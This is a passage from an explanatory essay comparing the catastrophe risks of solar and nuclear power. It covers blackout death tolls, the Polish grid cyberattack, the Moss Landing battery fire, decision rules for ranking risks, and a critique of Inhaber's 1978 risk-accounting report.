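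If a longer blackout had kept causing deaths at that rate, the toll would have passed 1,000 after about 60 hours. If deaths had risen by only a tenth, it would have taken more than a week. Extreme heat or cold could shorten that time. The death toll therefore depends heavily on how quickly power is restored. In 2025, hydropower and the grids of France and Morocco helped Spain and Portugal recover. Spain's competition regulator has warned that the process for restoring power has never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

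Large blackouts may already have killed more people than official counts suggest. In July 2012, a blackout in India affected about 600 million people, of whom perhaps 11,500 would die on an ordinary day. If deaths rose by 4–5% over three days, as they seem to have in Spain, the blackout killed about 1,500 people. The comparison with Spain is rough, and solar power played no part in India's blackout, but the example shows that a toll above 1,000 could go unnoticed unless someone studies the death records.

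### The Polish attack and the Moss Landing fire

On 29 December 2025, cyberattacks hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a large heat and power plant and a manufacturer. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, the farms lost contact with the grid operator but continued to generate electricity. The heat and power plant continued to supply heat to its customers. In August 2026, CERT Polska disclosed that attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant in December.

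The attack shows that a single group can reach many small sites on the same day, so spreading generation across thousands of sites gives less protection than it seems to. But losing contact with a solar farm is very different from losing its power, and the attack didn't show whether anyone could disconnect enough farms to bring down a grid. Attackers also don't need solar farms to threaten energy supplies in winter, as the two heat and power plants show.

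The Moss Landing fire in California is evidence about batteries, which count towards solar's risk only if the energy chain includes storage. On 16 January 2025, a fire broke out in a 300-megawatt system with about 100,000 lithium-ion batteries and damaged about 55% of them, according to the EPA's *2025 Moss Landing Battery Fire*. *Smoke from fire at California lithium battery plant raises concerns* (Rodriguez and O'Malley, 2025) reported that up to 1,500 people had to leave the area. They could return the next evening, and no deaths or injuries were reported, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Fire at Moss Landing Energy Storage Facility*. Workers began removing the batteries only in late September, according to the EPA.

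The batteries were not 100,000 independent trials, because the fire spread from one to another. The accident would count as severe in the Swiss database, which includes any evacuation of at least 200 people, but it was far from catastrophic, and the fire did not spread beyond the site. A design fault in a popular battery could cause fires at many sites, but each fire would still need to harm many neighbours to cause 1,000 deaths.

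The main danger to neighbours is toxic smoke. EPA's *Moss Landing Air* reports that measured levels of hydrogen fluoride, a poisonous gas from burning batteries, never exceeded California's health standards. However, the EPA explains elsewhere that it had only nine monitors and started measuring the morning after the fire began. The fire was already dying down by then, so the monitors may have missed the worst smoke. The absence of reported injuries is better evidence that the release was small, but a battery system in a dense city could put many more people at risk.

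### Losing the sun

A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could reduce sunlight for years, which would affect every solar panel at once. Varne, Blouin and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios on Renewable Energy Production*, modelled a war between NATO and Russia that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They used a climate simulation to estimate the sunlight at existing solar farms and assumed that output would fall in proportion to the loss of sunlight.

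In the first full year after the war, solar output falls by 74% and wind output by 41%. Recovery takes more than a decade. Northern countries outside the tropics keep at most 20% of their solar output, while tropical countries keep about 45%. In a world that ran almost entirely on wind and solar, total output would fall by 59%.

This would leave 153 exajoules of energy a year, slightly less than the 163 that people now use for food, water, heating and cooling. Growing food in the cold and dark would take more energy. But conventional crop production could fall by up to 89%, and under the attribution rule most deaths from the resulting famine would not count against solar. The war might destroy reactors and power lines too.

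Volcanic eruptions are a milder threat to solar power. Soot absorbs sunlight, while volcanic particles mostly scatter it, so more still reaches the ground. In the blog post *Blotting Out the Sun*, Vernon, an engineer, estimates that even an extreme eruption would reduce sunlight by 15% and solar output by 10–12%. A blog post is a weaker source than a climate model, and Varne and colleagues warn that their results are only a rough guide to other causes of reduced sunlight.

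None of these studies estimates how often the sun will dim. If the chance of such a war were one in 1,000 per year and reliance on solar added a million deaths, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. If solar supplied half of the world's present electricity, about 16,000 TWh a year, that would be 0.06 deaths per TWh, twice the published rate for nuclear power. But the chance of war and the number of added deaths are both invented, so it is better to report this risk separately than to base the comparison on it.

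### What a near miss adds to the estimate

A scenario such as nuclear winter adds a failure to the analyst's list and helps to estimate its size, but it is no evidence of how often it happens. A near miss is an actual event, so it can also affect the estimated frequency. The simplest way to use it is to split the rate of catastrophes into two parts:

rate of catastrophes = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

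The Iberian blackout raises the estimated rate of blackouts on solar-heavy grids. Suppose, as before, that such grids have run for 50 grid-years in total. With one blackout and the half-event added by the Jeffreys prior, the estimated rate is 1.5 ÷ 50, or 3% a year. If one such blackout in 100 kills at least 1,000 people, the rate of catastrophes is 0.03% a year. The rule of three gave only an upper limit of 6% a year, but estimating the blackout rate and the share of blackouts that become catastrophes separately lets the analyst use evidence about blackouts of every kind.

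The blackout is much weaker evidence about the second part. With the Jeffreys prior for a probability, which adds half a catastrophe and half a non-catastrophe, one blackout without a catastrophe gives an estimate of 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25%. That estimate isn't credible, because many large blackouts have ended without 1,000 known deaths. The example's 1 in 100 therefore has to come from that wider record, but the true figure could be closer to 1 in 10 if India's blackout did kill 1,500 people.

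The same reasoning applies to the other near misses. The Polish attack should raise the estimated chance that someone will attack many solar farms at once, but only slightly lower the estimated chance that such an attack would cause a collapse. Moss Landing should raise the estimated frequency of very large battery fires, and it is also modest evidence that such fires rarely kill people outside the site.

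An analyst can make a near miss look more alarming by choosing which grids and years to count after seeing the event. One blackout suggests a high rate if the analyst counts only Spain's few years of heavy solar use, but a much lower rate if the count includes all the world's solar-heavy grids. The analyst should choose grids with similar shares of solar power and similar voltage rules, including those that had no trouble.

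### Electronics, chemicals or grids

A reference class is a group of similar cases whose record an analyst uses to estimate a risk. Solar panels are electronic devices, solar factories are chemical plants and solar power stations are part of a grid, so an analyst could reasonably use any of these three classes. The table shows what each would imply about solar's risk.

| Reference class | Record | Assumed link to solar | Solar catastrophes per 100,000 TWh |
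| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electronics factories | None in about 60 years, counted as half an event | Solar is a tenth of the industry | 0.004 |
| Chemical plants | One (Bhopal) in about 75 years | Solar is a tenth of the industry | 0.007 |
| Solar-heavy grids, if 1 blackout in 100 is catastrophic | One blackout in 50 grid-years, counted as 1.5 | Solar is responsible for half the risk and supplies 100 TWh per grid-year | 0.15 |
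| Solar-heavy grids, if 1 blackout in 10 is catastrophic | Same | Same | 1.5 |

For the two factory classes, the calculation counts all the electricity that each year's new panels will generate over 30 years, about 19,000 TWh at the 2025 rate of growth. The shares and the 100 TWh are illustrative round numbers. A tenth is about right for solar's share of hydrochloric acid but far too high for many other chemicals.

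Both factory estimates are hundreds of times lower than nuclear power's recorded rate of 2 catastrophes per 100,000 TWh. An analyst who thinks of solar as electronics or chemicals will therefore conclude that it is far safer than nuclear, while one who thinks of it as part of a grid may find it only slightly safer. If solar were responsible for all the risk in the last row instead of half, its rate would be 3, higher than nuclear's.

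Solar power has factories and also depends on a grid, so all the classes apply to it. Because they cover different failures, the analyst should add their rates rather than choose one. The total is about 0.16 or 1.5, depending on how often blackouts become catastrophes, and nearly all of it comes from the grid. Averaging the rates would understate the risk, because the two low factory figures would bring down the result.

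Solar's clean record can't settle which total is nearer the truth. If an analyst starts with equal confidence in each, the record raises the probability of the lower one only from 50% to 54%, because the chance of no catastrophe in 12,500 TWh is 98% at the lower rate and 83% at the higher. Studies of how many people died in past blackouts, and full tests of the plans for restoring power, would improve the estimate much more than another few years of ordinary operation.

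## Ranking the two technologies under different decision rules

Even if everyone agreed on how often solar catastrophes happen, governments could still disagree about which technology is safer, because one might want to minimise average deaths and another the deaths in the worst accident. Spada and Burgherr's 2023 comparison of energy technologies in OECD countries found that these aims conflict. The EPR, a modern pressurised-water reactor, had the lowest fatality rate, and solar's was also very low. But nuclear power had by far the largest maximum consequence (the deaths in the worst single accident), while solar's was among the smallest.

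### How much of the ranking comes from the method

The comparison combines three kinds of evidence. The nuclear figures, from *Comparative risk assessment of severe accidents in the energy sector* (Burgherr and Hirschberg, 2014), rest on a probabilistic safety assessment that includes latent deaths. Spada and colleagues estimated the solar figures from chemical accidents in other industries. Their estimate covers only immediate deaths from manufacturing, so it leaves out falls from roofs and cancers that appear 20 years after a leak. The figures for most of the other technologies come from real accidents.

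A model can give nuclear power both a very low fatality rate and a very high maximum consequence, because it includes catastrophic accidents but assigns them a very low probability. Spreading Fukushima's 2,314 deaths over all the nuclear electricity ever generated gives 0.023 deaths per TWh. That is 28 times the rate that Burgherr and colleagues modelled in 2011 for an older Swiss reactor and about 19,000 times their rate for an EPR. This is partly because nearly all the Fukushima deaths came from the evacuation, while the model counts deaths from radiation.

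The estimated worst case for hydropower can change greatly with the method used. From the accident record, Burgherr and colleagues put the worst hydropower accident in OECD countries at 14 deaths. But they also cite a model of a large Swiss dam failing without warning, which estimated 7,125 to 11,050 deaths, about as many as their worst case for the older reactor. With two hours' warning, the estimate was 2 to 27 deaths.

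Solar's worst case has been studied much less than nuclear's. In *Health Effects of Technologies for Power Generation*, Hirschberg, Bauer and colleagues warned that it could be "much higher than indicated" and called for more work on hypothetical accidents in solar factories.

Dickey ranked solar first in a 2021 thesis supervised by Spada and Burgherr, but two years later the two supervisors ranked the EPR and biomass ahead of solar.

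### Four rules applied to the same numbers

Spada and Burgherr present their results as charts, so the death figures in this table come from Burgherr and colleagues' 2011 report, which shows the same pattern. The last column gives 95% confidence limits, calculated with the rule of three and similar methods. The older reactor's limit is based on the whole nuclear record, while the EPR's is based on its own record of about 20 reactor-years, at 12 TWh a year.

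| Option | Expected deaths per 100,000 TWh | Deaths in the worst accident | Upper limit on catastrophes per 100,000 TWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New reactor (EPR) | 0.12 | 48,800 | 1,250 |
| Older reactor | 83 | 10,240 | 6.3 |
| Solar panels | 2.8 | 5 | 24 |

Solar's worst case of 5 deaths is probably a default value. Five deaths is the threshold Burgherr and colleagues use for a severe accident, and they give the same worst case for onshore wind, although they report that no onshore wind accident had killed more than two people. Six people have since died in the water tank burst at Butibori.

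| Rule | Option favoured | What would reverse the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest expected deaths | EPR | A chance of about 1 in 1,000 that its safety model is badly wrong |
| Smallest worst case | Solar | A solar-caused blackout affecting 500 million people for 11 days |
| Lowest upper limit | Older reactor | About 35,000 TWh more solar electricity without a catastrophe |
| Limit that tightens in proportion to deaths | EPR | A limit that tightens somewhat faster |
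| Limit that tightens with the square of deaths | Solar | A worst solar accident of more than about 2,100 deaths |

The usual argument for minimising expected deaths is that the rule uses all the information. *Risk*, a chapter on decision theory, explains that a good rule should consider every outcome, not just the best, the worst or the most likely, and weight each by its probability. On the figures above, solar's expected deaths are 23 times the EPR's, and the older reactor's are 30 times solar's.

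But trusting the EPR's figure requires extraordinary confidence in the model. An accident that kills 48,800 people can add so little to the average only if it happens at most once in 4.6 billion GWe-years. At their 2025 output, the world's reactors would take about 15 million years to generate that much electricity. If there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true rate is nuclear power's published 0.03 deaths per TWh, the EPR's expected toll rises from 0.12 to about 300 deaths per 100,000 TWh.

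Solar's 2.8 is too low as well. The factory accidents described earlier come to more than 150 deaths per 100,000 TWh, and the published rate of 0.02 per TWh comes to 2,000. An analyst who corrects only one figure can make either technology rank first. When both figures are corrected, the ranking again depends on Chernobyl's latent deaths and installers' falls.

The rule of choosing the smallest worst case avoids these arguments about probability because it ignores probability. It ranks the EPR below the older reactor, although the EPR's expected toll is almost 700 times lower. Hirschberg (2016), in *Consequences of accidents in the energy sector*, noted the same conflict between the two measures. He also listed as an open question whether analysts should model the full range of accidents, only severe ones, or only the most extreme. Under this rule, that choice can determine the ranking, since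 someone can nearly always describe a worse accident than those already considered.

For solar, the worse accident would be a grid collapse. If a blackout affected 500 million people and raised their death rate by a third, as Spain's blackout may have done, the extra deaths would exceed the older reactor's worst case in just over two days and the EPR's in about eleven. The ranking would reverse only if solar caused the collapse and engineers took that long to restore power.

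Choosing the technology with the lowest upper limit mostly favors those with long records. Nuclear power as a whole ranks ahead of solar, but an EPR judged on its own record comes last, because its limit is about 50 times solar's. The limits also apply to the number of catastrophes rather than deaths. If Chernobyl killed 16,000 people, nuclear power's two catastrophes killed an average of about 9,200, and solar would have the lower limit on deaths if its catastrophes killed an average of fewer than 2,400. If Chernobyl killed only 433, nuclear power still has the lower limit.

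### A limit that tightens as accidents grow

Regulators sometimes draw a limit on a frequency-consequence curve, allowing small accidents to happen fairly often but large ones only rarely. If F(n) is the frequency of accidents that kill n or more people, the limit is

F(n) ≤ L ÷ n^α

where L is the frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death and α determines how fast the limit tightens. With α = 1, accidents that kill 1,000 people must be 1,000 times as rare as accidents that kill one. With α = 2, they must be a million times as rare. To compare two technologies, an analyst finds the value of n at which F(n) × n^α is largest for each, and prefers the technology with the smaller result.

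Suppose for simplicity that each option's worst accident causes all of its expected deaths. The score is then the expected deaths multiplied by n^(α−1), where n is the death toll of that accident. With α = 1, the scores are the expected deaths, so the EPR ranks better. With α = 2, the EPR scores about 6,000 (0.12 × 48,800) and solar 14 (2.8 × 5), so solar ranks far better. The ranking reverses at an α of about 1.34.

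Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that such limits are inconsistent. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give the earlier paper's example. One system has an accident with 10 deaths once in 10 years, and another has an accident with 100 deaths once in 100 years. Each is exactly at the limit if accidents with n or more deaths may happen 1/n times a year. If a regulator judges the two systems together, the limit doubles to 2/n. Accidents with 10 or more deaths then happen 0.11 times a year, against an allowed 0.2, and those with 100 or more happen 0.01 times, against 0.02. The combined system is therefore at no more than 55% of its limit, although each system alone was at 100%.

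The result changes because the rule depends only on the point where a curve comes closest to the limit, and the two systems' curves come closest at different points. A government could therefore get a different answer by assessing its reactors and solar farms as one power system instead of two. Evans and Verlander recommend minimising average harm instead. An analyst who thinks large accidents are especially bad can still give extra weight to deaths in those accidents.

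### Whether 1,000 deaths at once are worse than 1,000 separate deaths

One way to add that weight is to make the harm of an accident proportional to n^α, where n is the number of people it kills. If α is 1.2, one accident that kills 1,000 people is about four times as bad as 1,000 separate deaths. A government that accepted this would let nearly 4,000 people die separately to prevent 1,000 from dying together. Someone who objects that every death is an equal loss to the person who dies will set α at 1.

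There are reasons to set α higher. A large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a town, and survivors may lose their families, homes and jobs at once. Resources' *On Assessing Risk* suggests that preferring small routine risks to catastrophic ones may not be irrational. But these reasons don't determine what α should be. Whipple (1981) complained that risk comparisons lacked a solid basis for weighing catastrophic against chronic risks, and the exponent of 1.34 that reverses the ranking here is no easier to justify than 1.2 or 1.5.

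In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued that no function of the number of deaths can capture an accident's effect on society, partly because people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. Three Mile Island, for example, probably killed nobody but led to expensive changes at reactors around the world.

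Their argument is persuasive, and it suggests a better method than choosing an exponent. If a large accident would cause evacuations, bankruptcies or the closure of other plants, the analyst can estimate those harms directly. If it would reveal a flaw that other plants share, the analyst should raise the estimated frequency of further accidents. Also giving each death more weight would count the same effects twice.

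Slovic's surveys also help explain why nuclear power alarms people more than its death rate would suggest. In one, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. Later surveys found that people judge a hazard more harshly if it seems unfamiliar and if it inspires dread, as catastrophic and uncontrollable hazards tend to. Nuclear power scored high on both unfamiliarity and dread.

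These findings are evidence about public judgement, not about how often reactors fail. People dread reactors partly because they believe an accident could be catastrophic, so their dread isn't independent evidence for that belief. Dread can still matter to a decision, because frightened people may flee when staying indoors would be safer, and officials may move hospital patients who would be better off staying where they are.

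### Whether unknown odds deserve extra caution

The argument for choosing the lowest upper limit is that a poorly known risk deserves more caution than a well-known one with the same best estimate. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a bet in which many people show this caution. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. When offered a prize for guessing the colour of the next ball drawn, most people would rather bet on red than on black. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

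No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because preferring red to black implies fewer than 30 black balls and the second preference implies more than 30. People seem to be avoiding the unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. One rule that produces such choices is to judge each option by its least favourable plausible probability. Applied to catastrophe rates, this rule favours nuclear power, whose highest plausible rate is 6.3, over solar, whose highest is 24.

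Critics think these choices are mistaken and should not guide policy. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, pointed out that a person could toss a coin to decide between betting on black and betting on yellow. The chance of winning is then one in three, the same as for red, whatever the mix in the urn. The unknown odds therefore give no reason to prefer red. Going by upper limits can also lead a government to build the more dangerous technology.

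Raiffa's coin doesn't help much with power stations, because nobody can bet on both sides of solar's safety to cancel the uncertainty. Ambiguity aversion also reflects a sensible worry. Solar's estimated rate ranged from 0.29 to 8 per 100,000 TWh depending on the prior, so it is reasonable for an official to distrust any single figure. But the useful response is to look for evidence about how solar could fail.

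Nuclear power has unknown odds too. We know its rate of catastrophes better than solar's, but estimates of Chernobyl's toll range from 433 to 60,000, and estimates of an EPR's safety depend on a model that would take centuries of experience to confirm. Ellsberg's urn example doesn't show how to weigh these uncertainties against each other, so an ambiguity-averse government would have to decide which matters most to it.

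### Which technology precaution counts against

People on both sides appeal to precaution. Opponents of a new technology say its supporters should have to prove it safe, which counts against solar-based grids and new reactor designs. Opponents of nuclear power reply that precaution should apply first to the technology that has already forced the evacuation of two regions. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration is closer to the second view. It states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures.

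A precautionary rule that banned anything that might cause a disaster would rule out both technologies, along with the fossil fuels that would replace them. The rule is more useful if it requires a plausible mechanism for the disaster and precautions in proportion to the danger. A known mechanism, such as a core melt, deserves more precaution than an unspecified fear about solar panels. But Spain's blackout also showed a real mechanism, and it is fairly cheap to take precautions against a repeat, such as better voltage rules.

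Breakthrough Institute's *Perfectly Safe Energy Doesn't Exist*, an advocacy essay, goes further and argues that accident risk isn't a useful basis for choosing between technologies, because engineers can manage it separately. This is largely true of electrical hazards and falls in rooftop solar, which voltage rules and harnesses address, but less true of a large reactor, which holds a great deal of radioactive material however well its owners manage it.

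The essay criticizes selective citation of accidents but also cites them selectively, noting that a 2021 battery fire in Beijing killed two more people than all the nuclear plants in North America, Korea, Taiwan, China and Western Europe. This list leaves out Japan and the former Soviet Union, the sites of both nuclear catastrophes.

### What small units reveal, and what they can't

None of the four rules accounts for what people learn after they choose. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 years of operating one unit. Among the world's 415 reactors, it would appear about once every two and a half years, and each case could be expensive or dangerous. Among a million rooftop solar systems, it would appear 1,000 times a year, usually with the loss of one inverter or one roof. Manufacturers can then change the next year's product, while a reactor's basic design may stay in use for 60 years.

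Learning also depends on people telling each other what went wrong. American reactor operators set up an institute to share such lessons after Three Mile Island, and operators worldwide formed a similar association after Chernobyl. Crawford (2025), who studied an explosion at the Malaysian polysilicon plant in *OCIM August 2024 Fatal Accident Analysis*, knew of no organisation that promotes routine sharing of safety information across the solar silicon industry, and called this a major shortcoming. The same accident could therefore happen at several companies before all of them fix the cause.

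Experience with small units reveals much less about faults that appear only at scale, such as the weakness in Spain's voltage rules. Raising solar's share on a small grid first can expose such faults while limiting the harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 10,000 people if it appeared across a continent, but only 100 on an island. Going straight to the continent would mean 1,000 expected deaths, compared with 10 for an island trial, if the trial is sure to reveal the flaw.

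The trial saves 990 expected lives, but waiting for its results may cause more deaths than that. If the delay keeps coal plants running to supply 100 TWh a year, they will kill about 2,460 people annually at Our World in Data's rate of 24.6 deaths per TWh. Gas plants, at 2.8 deaths per TWh, would take about three and a half years to kill 990. It is therefore better to keep building solar while the trial runs and delay only the last increases in its share.

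### The deaths from choosing neither

Fossil fuels do most of their harm without any accident. Hirschberg and colleagues estimated the years of life lost to pollution from normal operation, including fuel supply and construction, at 59 per TWh for a coal plant, 27 for gas and 5 for an EPR, all with very good environmental standards. They equate one death from air pollution with about ten lost years, so these figures come to roughly 5.9, 2.7 and 0.5 deaths per TWh. They place most renewables in the same middle range as nuclear power.

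If these estimates are right, routine pollution from building and supplying an EPR does far more harm than its modelled accidents. Replacing gas with EPRs would prevent about 2.2 pollution deaths per TWh, more than three times nuclear power's death rate from accidents, even if Chernobyl killed 60,000 people. The figures leave out the effects of climate change, which would widen the gap.

A government that compared only the worst possible accidents would choose gas over nuclear power, even though gas kills many more people overall. Burgherr and colleagues estimate 77 deaths for a very large gas accident in OECD countries and 120 for a coal accident, far fewer than in the worst case for either reactor.

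Deaths from fossil fuels affect the choice between nuclear and solar whenever either one leaves a gap that fossil fuels fill. If solar supplies 80% of a country's electricity and gas the rest, the gas alone causes 0.56 deaths per TWh of the total supply. That is higher than nuclear power's accident death rate under every estimate of the Chernobyl toll except the highest. But reactors are slow to build. If a reactor takes eight years longer to build than a solar farm and gas supplies the electricity until it opens, the delay adds about 0.37 deaths per TWh over the reactor's 60 years of operation.

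## Checking a published comparison for errors

Most people who compare nuclear and solar power use somebody else's figures, and the ranking may depend on an assumption they never see. A 1978 Canadian report is good to practise on because its critics checked it almost number by number. Its author, Herbert Inhaber, a scientific adviser to Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, compared eleven energy systems when solar panels had almost no track record. By his figures, solar panels were about 70 times as dangerous as reactors per unit of electricity.

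### Days lost per megawatt-year

Inhaber's *Is Solar Power More Dangerous Than Nuclear?* uses a method he called "risk accounting". He estimated the materials and labour each system needs, from mining to operation, and used labour statistics to work out how many days workers would lose to accidents and disease. He then added the harm from transport, air pollution, waste and, for some systems, backup, and divided the total by the energy produced. To add deaths to injuries and illnesses, he counted each death as 6,000 lost days, or about 24 years of work.

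Suppose a megawatt-year of electricity needs 50 tonnes of steel, making the steel takes half a worker-year, and steelworkers each lose four days a year. The steel then adds two days (0.5 × 4) to the total. Inhaber's article gives a formula for this step that also divides by the number of tonnes, which yields days lost per tonne instead of per unit of energy. *Relative Energy Risk*, a later paper by Inhaber from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, labels the formula correctly.

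The table gives his results in days lost per megawatt-year. The last column converts them to deaths per TWh, using his figure of 6,000 days lost per death and 114 megawatt-years per TWh.

| | Workers | Public | Total | Equivalent deaths per TWh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | 8.7 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 0.19 |
| Solar panels | 188 | 511 | 699 | 13 |
| Wind | 282 | 539 | 821 | 16 |
| Coal | 73 | 2,010 | 2,083 | 40 |

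Inhaber explained that sunlight and wind are dilute, so collecting them takes a lot of equipment, and making the equipment injures workers. He attributed the harm to the public to air pollution from the coal that factories burn to make metals and from the backup that solar and wind power needed. For nuclear power alone, he used the highest published estimate of each risk, to avoid suspicion of bias.

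### How much of solar's risk was coal

Inhaber assumed that coal plants would supply electricity for the quarter of the time when there was no sun or wind and storage had run out. In *Errors in a Risk Assessment of Renewable Resources*, Rogers and Templin (1980) found that this backup accounted for 75% of the risk he attributed to solar panels and 64% of that he attributed to wind. His full report discussed this assumption, but they thought it "inexcusable" that his journal article and press release didn't. Rogers and Templin worked at the National Research Council of Canada, which coordinated the country's solar and wind research.

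We can reproduce their figure from the table. Coal backup supplies a quarter of the electricity, and a quarter of coal's 2,083 days is 521, which is 75% of solar's 699. About 502 of those 521 days are harm to the public, so solar power itself accounts for only 9 of the 511 public days. Subtracting the backup leaves 178 days for the three-quarters of the electricity that the panels supply, or 238 days per megawatt-year of solar electricity.

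The next table shows how solar's total changes with the backup assumption.

| Backup assumption | Nuclear (days) | Solar (days) | Solar ÷ nuclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coal supplies a quarter of the output for solar only (Inhaber) | 10 | 699 | 69 |
| Reactors supply that quarter instead | 10 | 181 | 18 |
| No backup for either | 10 | 238 | 24 |
| Coal supplies a quarter of the output for both | 528 | 699 | 1.3 |

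The last row is plausible, because reactors stop for refuelling and repairs. Inhaber himself put the yearly output of a large coal or nuclear plant at around 700 megawatt-years, or 70% of the maximum for a 1,000-megawatt plant. If coal plants made up the difference and their harm were counted against nuclear power, the huge gap between the two technologies would almost disappear.

John Holdren, an energy specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, led the most detailed critique of the report. Ehrlich and Ehrlich (1979) summarised the critique for a popular magazine in *The "Inhaber Report", Part 1*. They were Holdren's colleagues and openly hostile to Inhaber, but their argument about backup is sound. Every plant meant to run continuously needs some backup, and the solar plants in the report already had storage. The first solar plants would also have been used mainly to let coal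 plants burn less fuel when the sun was out. On Inhaber's own figures, each megawatt-year of solar electricity that replaced coal would have saved about 1,850 days.

An analyst who includes backup power should apply the same rule to both technologies and show the backup separately, so readers can see how the comparison changes if the backup is cleaner than coal.

### Errors in materials and labour

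Without backup, solar's total was still 24 times nuclear's. *Letters/energy* (1979), a letter to *Science* from the Canadian firm Lemberg Consultants, suggests that much of this remaining difference was also wrong. It compares Inhaber's totals with those of R. Caputo and colleagues, whose data he had relied on heavily. The two totals for nuclear power were about the same, but Inhaber's was 15 times higher for coal and 100 times higher for solar panels. Caputo's total was therefore about 7 days for solar and about 10 for nuclear, which reverses the ranking. Backup explains only about a factor of three of the hundredfold difference.

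The errors are easiest to trace for wind. Inhaber assumed about 760 tonnes of materials per megawatt-year, but Rogers and Templin cited a large American turbine design that needed 9.9 tonnes and a Canadian one that needed 6.9. His maintenance estimate implied a staff of eight for a turbine designed to run unattended. Rogers and Templin cut the materials by a factor of 100 and maintenance by a factor of 10, and removed the backup and storage. This reduced wind's total from 822 days to 11, almost the same as nuclear's. They stressed that they didn't believe the new figure either, because they didn't trust the rest of the analysis.

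According to the Ehrlichs, Inhaber misread a table, which made his estimate of the materials for a wind plant 50 times too high. He then confused the plant's annual and lifetime output, which added a factor of 20. Later he made the same mistake in the opposite direction, which cancelled the factor of 20 but left the factor of 50. The remaining error is half the one Rogers and Templin found, but either would greatly change wind's total.

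Inhaber's choice of system caused similar problems for solar heating. He assumed that a Toronto house would have 100 square metres of collectors and a 91-cubic-metre steel water tank. Rogers and Templin calculated that 36 square metres and a 3.2-cubic-metre tank would provide the same heat with less than a fifth of the steel. By also assuming sunnier weather and better equipment, they could lower the figure for solar heating to 6.2 days, below nuclear's 10.1. They said this showed that the method was too uncertain to rank the two, not that solar heating was safer. Whipple's *Energy Production Risks* also named badly specified systems as one of the main difficulties in comparing energy risks.

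Holdren's group also objected that Inhaber counted construction risks for solar systems but not for conventional ones. Inhaber's article charts the materials and construction time for conventional plants, so the dispute is over whether he included them in the risk totals. The Ehrlichs added that he classed most workers who build and maintain renewable systems as roofers and sheet-metal workers, who have some of the most dangerous jobs in construction.

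Inhaber used coal as backup for solar, so errors in coal's risk also affected solar's, and a reader who checked only the solar calculations would miss them. A second letter to *Science*, from Berkeley and also titled *Letters/energy* (1979), reported that he had based coal's upper death toll on sulphur dioxide emissions five times higher than those he said he was considering. This made coal's public risk 1.3 times too high. A quarter of the excess went into solar's total, adding about 116 days, which is more than 11 times the total for nuclear power.

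### Inhaber's replies

Inhaber was right to count the risks of mining and manufacturing materials. He argued that a risk doesn't go away "just because it happens to somebody else".

In his Oak Ridge paper, he also assumed that backup power would come from the usual national mix of power plants instead of from coal alone, and he reported public risk with and without backup. He argued that some backup was unavoidable, because customers expected to lose power for only about an hour a year and storing enough energy to guarantee that could be extremely difficult. These changes answered part of the criticism, but he still found solar riskier than nuclear power.

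His replies about the errors were less convincing. According to the Ehrlichs, he denied some of them and corrected others, but said the corrections didn't affect his main conclusions. For example, he had confused heat with electricity when estimating the risk of methanol fuel, which roughly tripled the result. He fixed this and pointed out that methanol's rank hadn't changed. But a ranking that stays the same after each separate correction can still change when someone makes all of them together, as Rogers and Templin showed for wind.

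Inhaber acknowledged that his data were imprecise. His *Science* article, *Risk with energy from conventional and nonconventional sources* (1979), described the results as "only a beginning". In the Oak Ridge paper he argued that the relative rankings were more reliable than the absolute values. That is true if the errors affect every technology about equally, since doubling all the totals leaves the order unchanged. But errors that multiply the materials for wind by 100 and leave those for reactors unchanged can alter the order.

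Suzanne Weaver, an editorial writer at the *Wall Street Journal*, defended the attempt in *Inhaber and the Limits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1979) and objected to the critics' abuse. Holdren had called the report "by far the most incompetent technical document" he had known adults to distribute. Weaver thought the critics were really upset by the idea of judging nuclear and solar power on one scale, and she complained that their letters to her newspaper didn't try to reach a different conclusion. She was right that insults don't refute a calculation, but the Lemberg letter, published in *Science* earlier that month, included a calculation that reversed the ranking.

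Some critics also thought the attempt worthwhile. *Risky business* (1979), an article from the consulting firm PRC Energy Analysis, criticised Inhaber's assumptions and poorly documented data but said his objectives deserved more research. Advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended in 1980 that comparisons include the materials, components and construction of every kind of plant.

Later work supported Inhaber's view that most of solar's risk comes from building it. The US Department of Energy (1981) compared solar satellites with six other technologies and found that ground-based solar and fusion plants had higher construction risks. Matching a 1,000-megawatt plant running all year would take nearly 20 solar plants of 200 megawatts each, because each would average only 26% of its maximum output. The recorded deaths in solar power, mostly in factories and during installation,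 also fit this view.

The size of his estimate has held up much less well. Without backup, his figure for solar is equivalent to 4.5 deaths per TWh, more than 50 times the rough estimate of 0.08 for installers' deaths on roofs. His figure is higher partly because he also counted injuries, illnesses and workers who make the materials, and because panels have improved much since 1978. But these reasons probably don't explain the whole difference, given the errors his critics found.

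### Seven checks for any comparison

Inhaber's report illustrates seven checks that a reader can apply to any comparison, usually with no more than a calculator.

- **Same harms.** Inhaber gave 6,000 days to every death, whether a 20-year-old died in a coal mine or air pollution killed a 90-year-old a week early. *Evaluation of AECB-1119, risk of energy production* (1978), a review in the regulator's own report series, advised comparing deaths, injuries and diseases separately. The 2023 comparison discussed earlier has a similar problem, because it includes latent deaths for nuclear power but not for solar.

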